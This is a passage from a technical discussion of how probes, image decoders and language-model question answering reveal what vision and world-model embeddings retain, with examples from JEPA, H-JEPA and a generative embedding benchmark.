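Probes and decoders can also disagree because they measure different things. *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) compares encoders trained with different parts of each image hidden. As the hidden parts became harder to work out from the rest, linear probes predicted the image's class more accurately but its pixels less accurately. Class accuracy was 62.4% for the four ways of hiding parts of the image that removed content that was harder to recover, and 43.1% for four others. An embedding that produces a worse picture can therefore be better for predicting the object's class. Hiding strips of the image was an exception, giving poor results for both class and pixels.

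### Probes and decoders fitted to the same embeddings

In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) used probes and decoders together to find out what a world model discards. Their model has up to four levels. Each level computes its embedding from that of the level below and predicts twice as far ahead. They expected the higher levels to lose details that change too quickly to predict over a long period.

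One test environment shows four rooms from above, with a red dot that the model controls and a blue dot that moves by itself. The blue dot moves smoothly but jumps to a random place about every 35 steps. After training and freezing the model, the team used the embeddings at each level to train a probe for each dot's position and an image decoder. The probes were small two-layer networks, so they could detect some nonlinear content. The team trained the decoder to minimize squared error.

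The two methods agreed. At higher levels, the probe's error for the blue dot rose, and the blue dot faded from the decoded image. The red dot stayed visible, and its position could still be recovered with the probe. The red dot is a useful control because it shows that the decoder can draw a dot from a high-level embedding when the position is available. Using both methods makes it less likely that the decoder merely left out a small object, or that the position merely became harder to recover with that probe. The probe evidence is also broader, since the probes were scored on 40,000 frames over three training runs, while the published pictures show one example.

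In another environment, a four-legged robot moves through a maze. At higher levels, its legs became less distinct in the decoded image and the probes recovered its body state less accurately, although the probes still recovered its position in the maze. The model also receives the robot's joint positions and velocities as numbers, so a correct leg pose in an image decoded from the lowest level doesn't show that the encoder got the pose from the camera image.

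The pattern appeared in only three environments, where the fastest part of the scene changed 3.1 to 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest. In three others, where this ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, the second level recorded everything about as well as the first.

Zhang and colleagues also decoded plans for a real robot arm, and the pictures became blurrier the further ahead the model predicted. They attribute the blur to the limits of the decoder, but the same decoder produced every picture, so the embeddings must also have changed, either by losing detail or by becoming unlike those the decoder was trained on. Probing the predicted embeddings for the gripper's position would help show whether they still encoded it.

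### Questioning an embedding in words

A probe tests only for the property it was trained to predict. The *Generative Embedding Benchmark* by Li and colleagues tests for many more by having a small language model answer questions from the embedding. When the seven encoders processed the image alone, scores on the 900 test questions ranged from 28.25% to 33.21%. A reference model with access to the image scored 84.30%.

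A language model can get much of such a score without any information about the image, as the controls with zeros and shuffled embeddings showed. With the right embeddings, the encoder in those controls scored 32.92%, which was 12.67 points higher than with zeros (95% interval 9.90 to 15.42) and 11.79 points higher than with shuffled embeddings (95% interval 9.06 to 14.50). These intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs, because the team trained each language model only once.

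The embedding closed about a fifth of the gap between the shuffled score and the reference model's score. Missing information doesn't account for all of the rest. The reference model had about two billion parameters, against 0.6 billion. The team had also kept only questions that another vision model, Gemini 3 Flash, could answer from the image, which favours any model given the image.

A low score can also result from a language model that fails to use what it receives. The language model scored 28.25% when given CLIP's image embedding alone, but only 4.97% when also given a CLIP embedding of the question. The second input still included the image embedding, so the drop can't be due to less information about the image.

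In one example, the language model could describe the scene in a basketball photograph and where things were, using an embedding made without the question. But it got the sponsor's name and the text and number on a jersey wrong. An image decoder given the same embedding might still draw a sharp number on the jersey. To test whether such a number came from the embedding, a researcher could ask for the jersey numbers in many photographs and compare the accuracy with the accuracy for shuffled embeddings.

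When an encoder processes an image together with a question, its embedding may be of little use for answering other questions. In one test, an encoder processed an image with a question about the number on one player's jersey. The language model was then asked for the colour of another player's jersey, and it answered "14" instead of "white".
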